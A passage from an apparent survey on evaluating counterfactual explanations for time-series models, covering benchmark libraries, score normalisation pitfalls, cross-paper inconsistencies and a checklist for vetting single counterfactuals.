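CFTS is one of two newer libraries that make such comparisons easier to repeat. It accompanies Schlegel and Seidl's survey and gives many methods a common interface. Schlegel's page *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Time Series Models* (2025) lists 28 of them. The library's realism metrics compare the autocorrelation and frequency content of the counterfactual with those of real data, and count violations of domain rules. These metrics can catch faults that the outlier detectors miss. According to the page, AI tools generated or enhanced parts of the code, and users should verify it.

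Schlegel and Seidl rate the families of methods from low to very high, based on published results and their own judgement rather than a single experiment. They rate realism as low to medium for optimisation-based methods, medium to high for evolutionary ones and high for segment-based ones. Some measurements disagree with these ratings, including the poor plausibility results described earlier for TSEvo, an evolutionary method, and DiscoX, a segment-based one.

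TSCFEval's *Benchmark Module* runs every method on the same data, trained classifier and test cases, and records which attempts succeeded. It can draw test cases equally from four bands of classifier confidence, which matters because a case near the decision boundary needs only a small change to switch class. Users can then find the methods that no other method beats on every metric, or combine the metrics into a weighted score.

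The weighted score's ranking of two methods can change depending on which other methods are compared, because it rescales each metric so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose method A has 90 per cent validity and 80 per cent inliers, and method B has 100 per cent validity and 70 per cent inliers. With equal weights, adding a third method with 50 per cent validity and 75 per cent inliers makes A beat B by 0.9 to 0.5. If the third method instead has 95 per cent validity and 30 per cent inliers, B beats A by 0.9 to 0.5.

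### Why scores rarely transfer between papers

Even validity varies from paper to paper. TSEvo's counterfactuals were all valid in Kan and colleagues' tests, 90 to 100 per cent valid in Chukwu and colleagues' tests, and 80 per cent valid in the CONFETTI comparison. Different settings probably explain some of this variation. Paredes Cetina and colleagues stopped TSEvo after 100 rounds and gave CoMTE a single donor, while Chukwu and colleagues allowed TSEvo 200 rounds. In the 2024 benchmark, the Wachter-style search needed a prediction weight of 10 instead of its default 0.1 to produce valid results, so using the default would have made this baseline look much weaker.

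In the 2024 benchmark, rankings for validity, largest change and plausibility also varied with the classifier, while those for total change and sparsity were fairly stable. Researchers still choose their own test sets. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, from November 2026, uses 13 datasets from an archive of more than a hundred.

Scores also depend on units and conventions. TSCFEval converts a distance d to a proximity score of 1/(1 + d). A change of 10 millimetres of mercury in blood pressure scores 0.09, but the same change in kilopascals is 1.33 and scores 0.43. In TSCFEval, a sparsity of 0.8 means that 80 per cent of readings changed, whereas in the CONFETTI paper it means that 80 per cent stayed the same. If the package that computes DTW isn't installed, TSCFEval uses Euclidean distance, so two teams running the same metric can compute different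 distances.

Leaving out failed attempts to find a counterfactual can reverse the ranking of methods. For each of four datasets, Kan and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start and checked how many counterfactuals also worked on it. They calculated this share over all correctly classified cases and again over only those with a valid counterfactual. Native Guide always found one, so its two figures are the same.

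| Dataset | Native Guide | SETS, all cases | SETS, valid cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | 82% | 72% | 88% |
| PowerCons | 57% | 26% | 67% |
| Strawberry | 71% | 54% | 64% |
| Wafer | 87% | 55% | 99.7% |

SETS does worse than Native Guide on all four datasets when failures are counted, but better on three of them when failures are excluded. Excluding failures may also leave only the easy cases. Kan and colleagues suspect that SETS ranked first for proximity on the multichannel datasets because it found few valid counterfactuals and could make only limited changes.

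### Checking one counterfactual

An average over a test set can't tell a physician whether a particular counterfactual is sound. *Evaluating the Quality of Counterfactual Explanations in Multivariate Time-Series*, which concerns repeated self-reports in mental health, includes scores for each individual explanation. The metrics above suggest a longer check:

1. Run the counterfactual through the classifier actually in use, after any rounding. Undo the changes too small to see in a plot and run it again.
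2. Compare every reading, and every change between readings, with hard limits set in advance. Reject the series if it breaks one.
3. Check the links between channels. Diastolic pressure must be below systolic, a tank's contents must match its flows, and a response can't come before its cause.
4. Score the series with at least two plausibility metrics that the search did not use, and score unused real series of the chosen class in the same way. If the counterfactual is more unusual than 95 per cent of them, find out why.
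5. Add noise the size of the sensor's known error, say 100 times, and count how often the prediction holds. For advice, also vary the action by as much as a person might miss it.
6. Mix the counterfactual with real series and show them to an expert who doesn't know which is which. Ask separately whether it could occur and whether the change is relevant, because a combined rating, like the one physicians gave DiCE, hides the reason for a failure.
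7. Name the action, who would take it and when, then recalculate the later readings and the prediction. If nobody can name one, the counterfactual may still explain the model, but it isn't advice.
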